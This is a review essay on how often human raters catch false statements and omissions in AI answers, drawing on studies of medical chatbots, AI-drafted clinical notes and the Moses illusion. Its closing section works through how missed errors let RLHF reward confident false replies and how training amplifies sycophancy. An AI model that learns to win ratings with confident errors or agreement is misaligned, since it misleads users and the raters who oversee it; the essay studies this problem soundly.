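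Raters probably miss fewer errors when an answer misstates a short source than when spotting the error requires outside knowledge. In Subbiah and colleagues' study, groups of three freelancers caught more than half of the faulty story summaries, while individual raters in Cecil and Freedman's study caught about a fifth of the faulty medical passages. Differences in the number of raters and the size of the text explain part of that gap. In a closer comparison, Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers reported a third as many inconsistencies as the researchers did, but only a fifth as many factual errors. Self-contradictions may also be easier to catch, though the radiologists' trouble with dates and units casts doubt on this.

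Among errors that raters need outside knowledge to catch, ordinary false claims about the subject may pass more often than false citations, but the evidence for this is the indirect comparison between raters and a judge. Invented details seem likely to pass often, because a search may turn up nothing that contradicts them. There is no good evidence for ranking swapped names, wrong numbers, wrong dates and reversed causes by how often they pass.

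## Whether raters notice missing information

A rater can check a statement by looking it up, but to find an omission, the rater has to compare the answer with something that contains the missing point. This could be the answer's source text, the needs of the person who asked, or a list of points that every such answer should cover. The number of omissions depends on which of these the rater uses.

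### One answer, three counts

Suppose a parent tells a chatbot that their eight-year-old daughter bumped her head at football this afternoon and now seems fine. They paste in a leaflet from the clinic and ask whether she can go to sleep. The chatbot replies:

> Yes, she can sleep as usual. Give her paracetamol if her head hurts. Take her to hospital if she vomits repeatedly or her headache gets worse.

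The leaflet also tells parents to go to hospital if the child has a seizure or is hard to wake, and to keep her away from football for now. The answer leaves out three things that are in the leaflet.

But the parent asked only about tonight, so the advice on football can wait. Most parents would call an ambulance for a seizure without being told to, but they might think a child who is hard to wake is just sleeping deeply. Judged by what this parent needs, the answer arguably has only one omission, the dangerous one of not mentioning difficulty waking.

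Finally, suppose a hospital has a checklist of six warning signs that all advice on head injuries must mention: the leaflet's four, plus slurred speech and clear fluid from the nose or ear. The answer mentions two of the six, so it omits four.

| Missing from the answer | Leaflet | Parent's needs | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to wake | Omission | Omission | Omission |
| Seizure | Omission | | Omission |
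| Slurred speech | | | Omission |
| Clear fluid from nose or ear | | | Omission |
| No football for now | Omission | | |
| **Total** | **3** | **1** | **4** |

A rater who reports only the missing advice about waking has a recall of 33%, 100% or 25%, depending on the standard.

Most questions to chatbots come without a source text, and even when there is one, a good summary has to leave some of it out. The most relevant standard for judging omissions is usually what the person asking needs, but raters can disagree about that. *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026), which is about mental health chatbots, applies such a standard by telling an LLM judge that an omission is a failure to include information the user requested, essential context or important caveats. The judge then grades the whole answer from 1 (nothing missing) to 10 (severe omissions),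 so it doesn't have to count individual omissions.

### Why a gap raises no doubt

When an answer leaves something out, raters have no claim to be suspicious of. Psychologists who study consumers call the tendency to overlook missing information **omission neglect**. *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions* (Mantel, Montag-Smit and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways it can happen. People may not notice that anything is missing, or they may assume that the missing details match the ones they have seen, as when they expect a beautiful product to work well. In the same way, a parent who reads two sensible warning signs may assume that the chatbot has covered the important ones.

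In one of their experiments, students read about four good features of a pen or a calculator and said how likely they were to buy it, on a scale from 1 to 7. Some of them first rated eight features, including four that the description hadn't mentioned. Among students in a neutral mood, the average likelihood of buying in the first session was 5.0 without this step and 3.6 with it. The researchers swapped the mentioned and unmentioned features for some participants, so the drop wasn't due to the missing features being less attractive.

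Another experiment used an advertisement for a holiday in Cancún. Rating the missing features beforehand lowered students' interest from 5.9 to 4.7 and raised their desire for more information from 4.5 to 5.9. The paper was mainly about mood, and students put in a good mood were less eager to buy even without rating the missing features, perhaps because they had noticed the gaps themselves.

In these experiments, the researchers inferred from lower interest that people had noticed an omission, but didn't directly measure how many did. Having to rate features one knows nothing about might lower interest for other reasons. Mantel and colleagues also mention earlier research suggesting that people have trouble noticing a missing feature because they take in an overall impression, but their own experiments don't test this explanation.

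They note that people often overlook missing features when they judge one product alone. This suggests that comparing two answers side by side could help raters of AI answers. If the other answer to the parent mentions waking, the rater is reminded of it. The comparison doesn't help if both answers leave it out, which may well happen when they come from the same model.

### Missing viewpoints and false facts

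Omission neglect suggests that raters should miss more omissions than false statements. In *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses*, Łajewska, Balog and colleagues (2024) tested a similar idea and found the opposite. They ran two studies with US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, one on factual errors and one on missing viewpoints.

For the first study, the researchers wrote four versions of an answer to each of ten questions. Two were correct, one with a source and one without. The other two contained errors, and one of these came with a source that didn't support it. One question was where to combine hiking with visits to wineries famous for Malbec. The correct answer recommended Mendoza in Argentina, and the false one recommended the Penedès region of Spain, which doesn't produce Malbec. Each of 96 workers saw one version of each answer and used four-point scales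 to rate its factual correctness, their confidence in its accuracy and their overall satisfaction. They could open the sources.

The second study had 27 workers and ten broader questions, such as how Watergate affected President Nixon's legacy. One version of the answer described both the damage to Nixon's reputation and its partial recovery later. Another mentioned some achievements but focused on the scandal, and a third covered only the damage. The workers rated how diverse and balanced each answer was, whether it made clear that there were several viewpoints, and how satisfied they were with it.

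Workers rated the one-sided answers lower for diversity and balance and were less satisfied with them. These effects were small to medium. Factual errors had no significant effect on workers' confidence or satisfaction. The paper also reports no significant effect on ratings of factual correctness, but its table gives a p-value of 0.014, below the paper's threshold of 0.05. The workers may therefore have noticed some errors, though probably not many. The table doesn't give an effect size. The effect of errors on ratings also varied from question to question.

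The workers in the second study were asked about diversity and balance, so they knew what to look for, much like students asked to rate a pen's missing features. But the workers in the first study were also asked to rate factual correctness, so prompting can't easily explain the difference between the studies. A likelier reason is that spotting the errors required knowledge most workers lacked. Few people know where Malbec grows, but anyone can suspect that an entirely negative account of a presidency leaves something out. The answer about the bumped head gives no such hint, because it reads the same whether there are two warning signs or six.

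The workers also didn't have to say which viewpoint was missing, so a low diversity rating doesn't show that they could have named it. The ratings therefore don't establish that people catch omissions in general more easily than false statements.

Workers had to explain their satisfaction ratings in their own words. In the first study, which didn't ask about completeness, 156 of the 960 comments mentioned missing or incomplete information, but only 60 of these came with a low satisfaction rating. Some workers evidently noticed gaps without being asked about them but decided they didn't matter much. The researchers hadn't deliberately removed anything from these answers, so the comments can't show how many gaps workers missed.

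### What doctors find missing from clinical notes

Doctors increasingly use software that listens to a consultation and drafts the record. Omissions are easier to define in these drafts because they can be compared with the conversation. Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation*, had five general practitioners listen to 57 mock consultations and take their own notes. For each consultation, the practitioners then corrected five other notes and listed every incorrect statement and omission. Models from before ChatGPT had written four of these notes and the consulting doctor had written the fifth, but the practitioners didn't know this.

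| | Incorrect statements | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Average per model-written note | 3.9 | 6.6 |
| Average per doctor's note | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| Agreement on the number (alpha) | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Overlap in the words listed | 0.43 | 0.27 |

The evaluators reported more omissions than incorrect statements, but they agreed less about the omissions. For one pair of evaluators, agreement on the number of omissions was no better than chance. Alpha here compares only the counts, so two evaluators who each listed six omissions would count as agreeing perfectly even if they listed different ones. The last row compares the wording of what they listed, with 1 meaning identical text.

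Moramarco and colleagues attribute the disagreements partly to mistakes and partly to style, since some doctors record nearly everything and others only the most important facts. An evaluator who didn't list a missing fact may have overlooked it or may have thought it didn't belong in the note, so a miss rate can't be calculated from the low agreement.

Under the instructions, evaluators also counted some errors twice. If a patient mentioned streaks of blood on wiping but the note recorded no blood in the stool, evaluators listed the false claim as an incorrect statement and the missing detail as an omission. The 6.6 omissions per note therefore include some errors that were also counted as incorrect statements.

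*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 pilot with real patients at a Californian health system. Physicians reviewed 356 AI-drafted notes from their own appointments. They reported an omission in 18% of the drafts and a hallucination, meaning something that nobody had discussed, in 11.5%. Nine drafts had a hallucination that the physician thought could cause serious harm, and seven had such an omission.

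The survey asked whether the draft left out anything that the physician would have included if writing it without AI. Only one physician reviewed each draft, a median of about four hours after the appointment, and nobody compared it with a recording. A physician who had forgotten a symptom by then would have had no reason to notice that it was missing from the draft. The survey can't rule out that physicians noticed 90% of the hallucinations but only half of the omissions, in which case about 13% of drafts actually contained hallucinations and about 36% had omissions.

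*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* similarly found that ten physicians mentioned missing information more often than hallucinations in 147 comments on AI summaries of patients' records. These studies show that doctors often notice omissions, at least when they know the case, but they don't measure what share of omissions doctors notice.

### Reasoning without a detection rate

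In *For the record*, O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) reviewed 57 studies of AI documentation in dentistry and wider healthcare. They write that omissions "may be particularly difficult to identify" because the reader has to recognize what is absent. They cite four studies of AI-written notes but give no detection rate for omissions or false statements, so the claim is plausible but rests, in the review, on reasoning about the task. The review also reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in notes made with speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, but it doesn't separate omissions from other errors.

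It also gives rates of 1.47% for hallucinations and 3.45% for omissions, which can't be compared directly because the first is a share of the sentences in the notes and the second is a share of the sentences in the transcripts. For a transcript of 100 sentences and a note of 20, these rates would mean about 3.5 omissions and 0.3 hallucinations, or nearly 12 omissions for every hallucination.

No study cleanly measures both the share of omissions and the share of false statements that raters catch in AI answers. The closest is an experiment by Shen and colleagues, in which radiologists checking radiology reports caught planted omissions and planted wrong words at almost the same rate, just over 60%. But people had written those reports, and many of the omissions left evidence elsewhere in the text. In the paper's example, the description mentions thickened, fluid-filled sinuses, but the conclusion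 is that the scan is normal. The planted omissions also included dropping the "no" from "no fracture", which produces a false statement.

A fair test would make two faulty copies of a correct answer. In the bumped-head example, one copy would leave out the advice about waking, and the other would say it is normal for the child to be hard to wake. Different raters would judge each copy under the same instructions, without knowing that it contained an error. Don-Yehiya and colleagues created both deletions and false changes in the same set of answers, but tested whether models could repair them, not whether people noticed them.

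### Guidelines that leave omissions out

Some rating guidelines, such as those used by Hosking and colleagues and by Cecil and Freedman, give raters no proper place to record an omission. This is understandable when raters mark words or judge an answer section by section, because a missing warning isn't in any particular section.

Other guidelines count only omissions that a reader can find from the text alone. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* counts an omission if a finding appears in the description but not the conclusion, or the other way round. A fracture that the radiologist overlooks and mentions in neither place doesn't count. This rule lets people check reports without looking at the images, but it excludes the omissions that are probably hardest to find.

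A recall figure from a study with such guidelines doesn't apply to the omissions they exclude. Answers that make few claims can also score better under these guidelines. A chatbot that replied only "Yes, she can sleep as usual" would give a rater fewer statements to mark as false than one that tried to list all the warning signs.

### Turning a gap into a question

A checklist tells the rater what to look for, such as whether the answer says to go to hospital if the child is hard to wake, so the rater doesn't have to work out what might be missing. This resembles the extra step in the experiments with pens and holidays, where a list of unmentioned features was enough to change people's judgments.

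Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *DOCLENS*, build such lists automatically for medical text. GPT-4 splits a reference written by a person, such as a doctor's note, into claims that each state one fact. A model then decides, for each claim, whether the generated text supports it. The score is

claim recall = reference claims that the text supports / all reference claims.

The answer about the bumped head covers two of the hospital's six warning signs, so its claim recall is 33%. This figure describes the answer, not a rater. Xie and colleagues also measure conciseness and support from the source. They report that their measures agreed with medical experts' judgments much better than existing automatic measures did.

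The method misses any omission that the reference shares. In Moramarco and colleagues' study, evaluators found an average of 3.9 omissions in notes that doctors had written. A checklist based on one of those notes would lack the same facts, so a model-written note could leave them out and still get a perfect score.

Careful checking also takes time. Each of Moramarco and colleagues' evaluators spent about 30 hours on 285 notes, or just over six minutes per note, including listening to the consultations. Long lists of criteria can also overwhelm raters. Moramarco and colleagues cite an earlier study in which three experts rated 40 generated notes on 30 criteria and found the scale too difficult and detailed.

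A fixed list may also contain points that a particular person doesn't need. If raters penalize every missing item, an answer that sensibly leaves out irrelevant advice will score worse than one that includes it. The people writing the list, instead of the raters, have to decide which missing points count as omissions. They may disagree too, but they can settle the question once for all raters.

Software can reduce the work of finding omissions by suggesting them for people to confirm. *OmitEHR* (2026) describes a system that predicts which sentences in a patient's record are important and checks whether an AI-written summary includes them. Checking a summary takes less than 20 seconds and costs between 3 and 13 cents. Two clinicians reviewed the system's suggestions for 25 hospital admissions. The summaries had an average of 5.6 meaningful omissions that at least one clinician confirmed.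 This average excludes omissions that the system didn't suggest.

Simply asking a language model whether a text is complete works much less well. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested eight designs of LLM judge on faulty clinical notes paired with intact versions. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, the judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the fault was added or altered content, but 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission. The best design, which explicitly considered completeness and combined eight attempts, still did no better than chance on omissions where the original note stated a fact twice and the faulty note kept part of it.

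Language models may also be poor at checking whether a checklist is complete. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) tested three sizes of the model Qwen2.5 on lists of acceptable answers to 240 questions. The researchers had added two wrong entries to some lists and removed two correct ones from others. The models caught between 71% and 86% of the wrong entries, but the two smaller models restored only 10% and 15% of the missing ones. The largest restored 37.5%, but suggested more than five unnecessary additions for each list that was already complete.

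## How much knowledge of the subject helps

Expertise can help a rater catch errors in several separate ways. Suppose a chatbot writes that cold weather is the main cause of pneumonia. A nurse knows that infections cause it and can reject the claim from memory. A rater with no medical training may know that the website of Britain's National Health Service covers pneumonia, and look there. Another untrained rater would normally accept the claim, but the rating form requires a link to a source, so they search and find that the claim is wrong.

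Knowing a fact, knowing where to check it and being required to check it don't always go together. A nurse may feel too sure to look anything up, and a rater who has to supply a link can paste one without reading the page. Most studies of expertise vary more than one of these factors at a time, which may be why medical experts do best in one study and worst in another.

### Medical experts and laypeople

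Agarwal, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *MEDHALU*, compared medical experts with laypeople directly. They had GPT-3.5 write false answers to health questions from three existing collections: HealthQA, with questions written by medical experts; LiveQA, with questions the public sent to the US National Library of Medicine; and MedicationQA, which is mostly about drugs. About three quarters of the 2,077 answers were meant to be false, including one much like the pneumonia claim.

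The researchers then recruited 30 people with a degree in medicine or health and 30 people without one to judge a sample of 500 answers. Raters marked each answer as containing a hallucination or not. The main score is based on F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Agarwal and colleagues calculated this separately for spotting false answers and for recognizing correct ones, then averaged the two. A perfect rater scores 1.

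| | HealthQA | LiveQA | MedicationQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical experts | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Laypeople | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Llama 2 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The experts beat the laypeople on all three collections. Both groups did worst on LiveQA, where a rater who called every answer false would have scored about 0.42.

The published scores also allow a rough estimate of recall, assuming the sample had the same share of false answers as the full collection. On HealthQA, the experts rejected about three quarters of the false answers and the laypeople about 60%. Both groups rejected about one in ten correct answers, so the experts weren't just more suspicious.

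The labels are the weak point of this study. An answer counted as false if the researchers had told GPT-3.5 to make it false. In one example, the question was what damage hydrogen peroxide ear drops would do to a broken eardrum, and GPT-3.5 wrote only, "Be very careful. Hydrogen peroxide can damage you." This doesn't answer the question, but a rater could fairly find nothing false in it. Agarwal and colleagues report almost perfect agreement between the experts and the intended labels, with a kappa of 0.83. That is hard to reconcile with the experts' accuracy, which was 81% on HealthQA, 73% on MedicationQA and only 59% on LiveQA. Bad labels would lower both groups' scores, though, so the gap between the groups is more believable than either score.

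When the researchers asked how they had spotted false answers, the experts described combining their own knowledge with searches of trusted sites, including WebMD and UpToDate, a reference work for clinicians. So the gap doesn't come only from what the experts remembered, and laypeople may have searched less or used worse sources.

The models' low scores are out of date. GPT-5 caught far more of the known errors in Cecil and Freedman's medical answers than any group of human raters did.

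Experience within a profession can also matter. Among the radiologists in Shen and colleagues' study, senior readers caught far more errors in dates and units than trainees did.

### Narrow criteria and two weeks of training

Even without specialist knowledge, people can do much better than the medical experts in Agarwal and colleagues' study if the task suits them. *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (Kamoi, Das and colleagues, 2024) introduced ReaLMistake, a benchmark of 900 responses from GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B with naturally occurring errors. Human annotators judged whether each response in a sample of 210 contained an error, and their average F1 was 95.7 out of 100.

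The paper calls these annotators experts. They were university faculty and graduate students, but the tasks they worked on needed little specialist knowledge. In one task, the model had to write a mathematics problem that met a list of requirements. In another, it had to check a claim against a supplied text. In the third, it had to answer a factual question, or classify the question as unanswerable if it contained a mistake. The mathematics was at high-school level, and the facts were in Wikipedia.

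Kamoi and colleagues chose these tasks because people can agree on what counts as an error in them. They avoided summarization, for example, because readers disagree about which points a summary should include. They also dropped the 3.8% of cases that involved a matter of opinion or an error outside their four categories. The annotators therefore rarely had to decide whether an error was serious enough to count, or whether an answer should have said more.

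The annotators were also unusually well prepared. They had nine pages of instructions and practiced on five difficult examples from each task. The researchers gave them detailed feedback, and anyone who made major mistakes got five more examples. Training everyone took about two weeks. For the benchmark, annotators spent about six minutes on each case, and a second person verified every label. The responses were short, averaging between 75 and 168 tokens (words or pieces of words).

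The F1 of 95.7 partly reflects how common errors were. They appeared in 62% to 63% of GPT-4's responses and 80% to 81% of Llama 2's, so an annotator who marked every response as faulty would have had an average F1 of about 83. The annotators missed about one in eight of GPT-4's faulty responses. Their recall on GPT-4's responses was 81.8% for the mathematics problems, 95.5% for the claim checks and 86.4% for the factual questions. They caught nearly all of the faulty responses from Llama 2, a weaker model.

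An annotator who spotted only one of two errors in a response still got full credit, because the verdict covered the whole response. The reference labels also came from trained annotators, so the score measures agreement. An error that all of them missed would not lower the score.

### Medical professionals with the lowest recall

Average recall in Cecil and Freedman was 21%, but it varied widely between groups of raters, and the order of the groups is surprising. The table uses the verdicts of the medical experts who later reviewed the disputed passages. These experts were not the medical professionals in the last row.

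| First-pass raters | People | Source required | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 6 | Yes | 37% | 90% |
| Students in medical training | 6 | Yes | 22% | 89% |
| Medical professionals | 8 | No | 12% | 80% |

With the fact-checkers' verdicts as the reference, recall was 35%, 23% and 11%, so the order doesn't depend on which panel was right.

Cecil and Freedman suggest that the medical professionals, who didn't have to find a source, may have relied more on what they already knew. If this explanation is right, having to find a source helped raters more than a medical career did.

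But the study was not designed to compare the groups, and several other explanations are possible. The groups read different passages, which were not assigned at random. Medical professionals judged 1,515 passages and AI researchers only 753, and the researchers' passages may have contained errors that were easier to spot. Each group had only six to eight people, so one or two unusually careful or careless raters could change its average a lot. The AI researchers also worked on a related project, so they may have known better than the medical professionals what mistakes chatbots make.

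Medical professionals might also have noticed some errors and let them pass, because a doctor may be more willing than a student to judge an error harmless.

The medical professionals seem to have been worse than the AI researchers at telling errors from correct text, or to have judged a harder selection of passages. A general reluctance to mark errors explains the figures less well. Suppose each group read 1,000 passages, of which 400 contained an error, about the same share as in the whole dataset. The medical professionals would catch 48 errors and raise 12 false alarms. The AI researchers would catch 148 and raise about 16. If the professionals had only wanted more evidence before marking an error, they should have raised far fewer false alarms than the AI researchers.

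These recall figures exclude omissions, but there is no sign here that the medical professionals found more omissions either. Missing information came up in 25% of their comments, compared with 18% of the AI researchers' and 14% of the students', but the professionals made few comments in total. Their 25% is about 37 comments on some 1,500 passages, while the AI researchers' 18% is about 33 comments on half as many passages.

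The experts in Agarwal and colleagues' study did better than laypeople, and they also looked things up, so medical training doesn't necessarily make people worse at finding medical errors. The two studies are compatible if knowledge helps people who check but also makes some people less inclined to check.

### Four faulty drafts and twenty doctors

Doctors can miss dangerous mistakes even in routine work that they know well. Biro and colleagues tested this in a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*. Twenty primary care physicians in the Baltimore and Washington area read 18 messages from fictitious patients, each with an AI-written draft reply. They could edit each draft before "sending" it. Four of the drafts were faulty, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*:

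- One had a typo in the name of a medication.
- One gave outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination.
- One failed to recognize urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- One treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

According to Epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to address each fault adequately. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* puts the average physician's miss rate at 66.6%. Only one physician corrected all four drafts.

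Some physicians probably didn't read the drafts closely. For each fault, seven to nine of them sent the draft unchanged, while at least four others edited it but left the fault in place. Those who edited must have given the draft some attention.

Physicians may have missed the outdated vaccine guidance because their own knowledge was out of date, and some may have seen the typo but thought it too small to matter. Neither explanation fits the case of the child with ketoacidosis. The message described textbook signs of a condition any primary care physician should know, yet only five of the 20 physicians flagged the problem.

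In a survey afterwards, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the 14 sound drafts may have made physicians less watchful. This fits the earlier finding that people miss more targets when targets are rare, but the study didn't test that effect, because every physician saw the same share of faulty drafts. Two of the faults were also largely omissions, so to notice them the physicians had to think about the patient's message independently of the draft. Medical Economics mentions a related explanation from the study, that people find it harder to think of another diagnosis once they have read a plausible one.

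The study can't show how much medical knowledge helped, because everyone who took part had medical training. Laypeople might have missed all four faults. The physicians were also answering patients rather than rating a chatbot, and a rater whose only job is to find mistakes may do better. Still, the study shows that a doctor's approval is weak evidence that an AI-written message is safe.

### Knowing a fact without using it

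Psychologists use the term **knowledge neglect** for failing to notice a false statement despite knowing the fact that contradicts it. The best-known example is the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" Most people answer "two", although many of them know that the ark was Noah's.

T. D. Erickson and M. E. Mattson first showed in 1981 that people can miss errors even when they know the correct facts. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) summarizes their experiments. Erickson and Mattson warned participants that some questions might be distorted and impossible to answer, but people who had the relevant knowledge still answered 52.3% of the distorted questions as if nothing were wrong. The rate fell to 26.5% when the researchers turned the questions into statements that began with the wrong name and asked whether each was true or false.

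People were also more likely to accept a wrong name that was close in meaning to the right one, and replacing Noah with Nixon eliminated the illusion. One explanation is that people only partly check a sentence against memory, and accept it if enough of it matches. Moses is a biblical figure, like Noah, so the sentence seems right.

Speckmann and Unkelbach measured how much of this failure comes from ignorance. They gave 200 online workers 40 multiple-choice questions, half of them distorted, and every question included an option to say that it couldn't be answered as written. Afterwards they asked directly for each fact, such as which biblical figure took the animals on the ark. Participants fell for 54% of the distorted questions overall and 52% of those where they could supply the correct fact, so ignorance accounted for very little of the failure.

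The same lapse occurs in people's own fields. Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, asked graduate students in biology and history questions about both subjects and told them to watch for errors. One history question asked in which US state the forty-niners were searching for oil, though they were looking for gold. The students missed fewer errors in their own field but still missed some, even when the wrong words were bold and underlined. The students are unlikely to have skipped words in bold, so they must sometimes have read the error without comparing it with what they knew.

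People who appear to miss the error might notice it but politely answer the question that the researcher seems to have meant. Lynne Reder and Gail Kusbit tested this idea by telling some participants to ignore small distortions and others to report them. If people normally notice a distortion and then choose to overlook it, reporting it should be easier, because they can skip the second step. Speckmann and Unkelbach report that participants were slower and made more errors when they had to report distortions, so they do seem to have missed them.

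Paying people to be careful doesn't help much either. In another of Speckmann and Unkelbach's experiments, 315 students were offered no bonus, up to €6 or up to €12 for right answers, and lost money for wrong ones. On average, those with no bonus fell for 9.6 of the 20 distorted questions, and those with the largest bonus fell for 8.1. The total number of right answers didn't rise significantly. Frequent errors do seem to make people more alert. *Memory and the Moses illusion* found that its participants were better at catching distortions when these were more common.

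A trivia question about the ark draws attention to the number of animals, not to Moses, whereas a rater judging accuracy should be thinking about whether each claim is true. The drop from 52.3% to 26.5% in the true-or-false version suggests that rating claims one at a time should reduce knowledge neglect. Giving a long answer one overall score seems closer to answering the trivia question, because the rater is thinking about how useful the answer is and may take its details for granted.

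Something similar appears to happen with chatbot answers. The medical expert on Cecil and Freedman's panel who at first accepted ulcerative colitis as a cause of greasy stools evidently knew enough to reject it. Ulcerative colitis is close in meaning to Crohn's disease, which can cause greasy stools, much as Moses is close to Noah. Chatbots probably make factual errors of this kind more often than absurd ones like putting Nixon on the ark.

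### Making people look things up

If people don't reliably use what they know, giving them the facts might help more than choosing people who already know them. *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 560 people in the United States. Some of its researchers had worked on the earlier experiment with minor and major falsehoods, and they used the same kind of material. Each participant saw nine answers to general questions, three of them true, three with a minor falsehood and three with a major one. GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 wrote the answers.

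The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group saw only the questions and answers. Another also saw the top three Google results for each question. The third group had to run a Google search, starting from a query the researchers had typed in, and upload a screenshot of the results. Everyone rated each answer from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate).

| Group | True answers | Minor falsehoods | Major falsehoods |
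|---|---|---|---|
| No search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Results supplied | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Seeing supplied search results and running a search both lowered the ratings of false answers, but only running a search raised the ratings of true answers. The gap between true answers and minor falsehoods was 0.32 points without search results, 0.62 with supplied results and 0.74 with the participants' own searches. Because the assignment was random, this is better evidence for making people check than the comparison between Cecil and Freedman's groups.

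Even so, people who had searched rated minor falsehoods 3.42 on average, which is on the accurate side of the scale. About 91% of the search results contained at least one correct answer, so people usually had the information to do better. Some participants presumably didn't read the results carefully, or didn't notice that they conflicted with the answer. The average ratings don't show what share of the falsehoods people caught.

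Searching also made people more confident in their verdicts on true answers. Those who ran their own searches rated their confidence at 4.32 out of 5, compared with 3.91 for people who saw no results. For minor falsehoods the figures were 3.73 and 3.53, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. A project that gives more weight to confident raters might therefore favor those who had searched. That would usually be sensible, but these raters could still be confident about a falsehood they had missed.

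The questions again came from TruthfulQA, and a simple web search usually settles questions about common misconceptions. Search should help less when the answer is in a long technical document or when sources disagree. Participants in Nahar and colleagues' experiment also checked only one short answer at a time. Cecil and Freedman's first-pass raters could satisfy the rules with one source for a whole answer.

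The fact-checkers who reviewed disputed passages for Cecil and Freedman first gave a verdict from their own knowledge, then read the earlier comments, and then had to find evidence about each passage. In 35% of their first verdicts, they wanted to do research before deciding, compared with 12% for the medical experts. After searching, they concluded that about two thirds of these undecided passages contained an error. They also found an error in roughly a fifth of the passages they had first called correct, but they rarely changed their minds about passages they had first thought were wrong.

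These figures probably overstate how much a search would change an ordinary rater's verdicts. All the passages had already aroused some suspicion, and the fact-checkers had read other people's objections before they searched. However, they could also revise their first verdicts, which would hide some of the changes. Still, the pattern fits the idea that looking things up mainly helps people find errors they would otherwise have passed or left undecided.

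### More time

Checking takes time, so a short limit should make raters rely on memory and on how an answer sounds. None of the experiments above varied the time allowed, and comparisons between studies are only suggestive. Agarwal and colleagues gave raters two hours for 50 answers, or 2 minutes 24 seconds each, which might be enough to look up one claim but not several. Kamoi and colleagues' annotators spent about six minutes on each response, and did much better on responses that were also short. But they also had better training and clearer criteria, so it is impossible to say how much of the difference was due to time.

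Wen and colleagues, who studied how RLHF affects people's judgments, gave raters three minutes per answer in one of their tasks. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers typically spent less than three minutes on a pair of answers.

More time doesn't guarantee that people catch errors, though. McAleese and colleagues' programmers spent far longer on each piece of code and still caught fewer planted bugs than ChatGPT. The researchers blamed both gaps in knowledge and too little time.

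## What missed errors do to a model trained on the ratings

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether household bleach is an acid, and a rater chooses between two replies. The first is correct but cautious: "I believe it's alkaline, though you may want to check." The second confidently gives the wrong answer: "Yes, bleach is a mild acid." If the rater picks the second, the developer records the wrong answer as the preferred one.

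Let *r* be the probability that a rater spots the error, and assume that anyone who spots it picks the correct reply. A rater who misses it has to choose on other grounds, and picks the confident reply with probability *q*. The wrong reply then wins with probability

(1 − *r*) × *q*.

The table sets *q* at 0.7, an invented figure. The first row uses 21%, the average recall of the raters in Cecil and Freedman's medical study. The last column shows how far ahead the reward model has to put the wrong reply to reproduce these choices. Inverting the reward model's formula gives this lead as ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)), where *P* is the probability that the wrong reply wins.

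| Raters who spot the error | Wrong reply wins | Reward lead of the wrong reply |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | 55% | +0.21 |
| 29% | 50% | 0 |
| 50% | 35% | −0.62 |

A wrong reply earns more reward than a correct one only if raters miss enough errors and also like something that comes with the wrong reply, such as confidence. If raters who miss the error choose at random, so that *q* is 0.5, the wrong reply wins only 40% of the time at a recall of 21%. The correct reply still earns more reward, though its lead is smaller than it should be. The break-even recall, below which the wrong reply earns more, is 1 − 1/(2*q*), or 17% when *q* is 0.6 and 44% when it is 0.9. It never exceeds 50%, so raters who spot more than half of the errors will favor the correct reply however much they like confidence.

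Real raters could do better or worse than this. A rater who sees two conflicting replies side by side can tell that one must be wrong, so recall might be above 21%. But some raters who spot an error may not mind it. If a fifth of those who spot it still pick the wrong reply, that reply wins 45% of the time at a recall of 50%, instead of 35%. Adding raters doesn't necessarily help. If three independent raters vote and the developer keeps the majority choice, the wrong reply's win rate in the first row rises from 55% to 58%.

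The reward model learns patterns shared by the answers raters preferred and applies them to new questions. Confident wording is likely to be one of these patterns, since assertive answers tended to get higher scores in Hosking and colleagues' study. The reward model may then favor a confident false answer on a subject that no rater saw.

### How training widens a small lead

Developers next adjust the chatbot to earn more reward, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze what this step does under ideal conditions. Their subject is sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief, but the mathematics covers any unwanted trait. If an answer has reward *R*, then

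new probability = old probability × e^(β*R*) / *Z*,

where β is the strength of the training pressure and *Z* is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The next table applies this to a chatbot that starts out giving each of the two replies about bleach half the time.

| Training pressure (β) | Wrong replies if raters spot 21% of errors | Wrong replies if raters spot 50% of errors |
|---|---|---|
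| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 55% | 35% |
| 5 | 74% | 4% |
| 10 | 89% | 0.2% |

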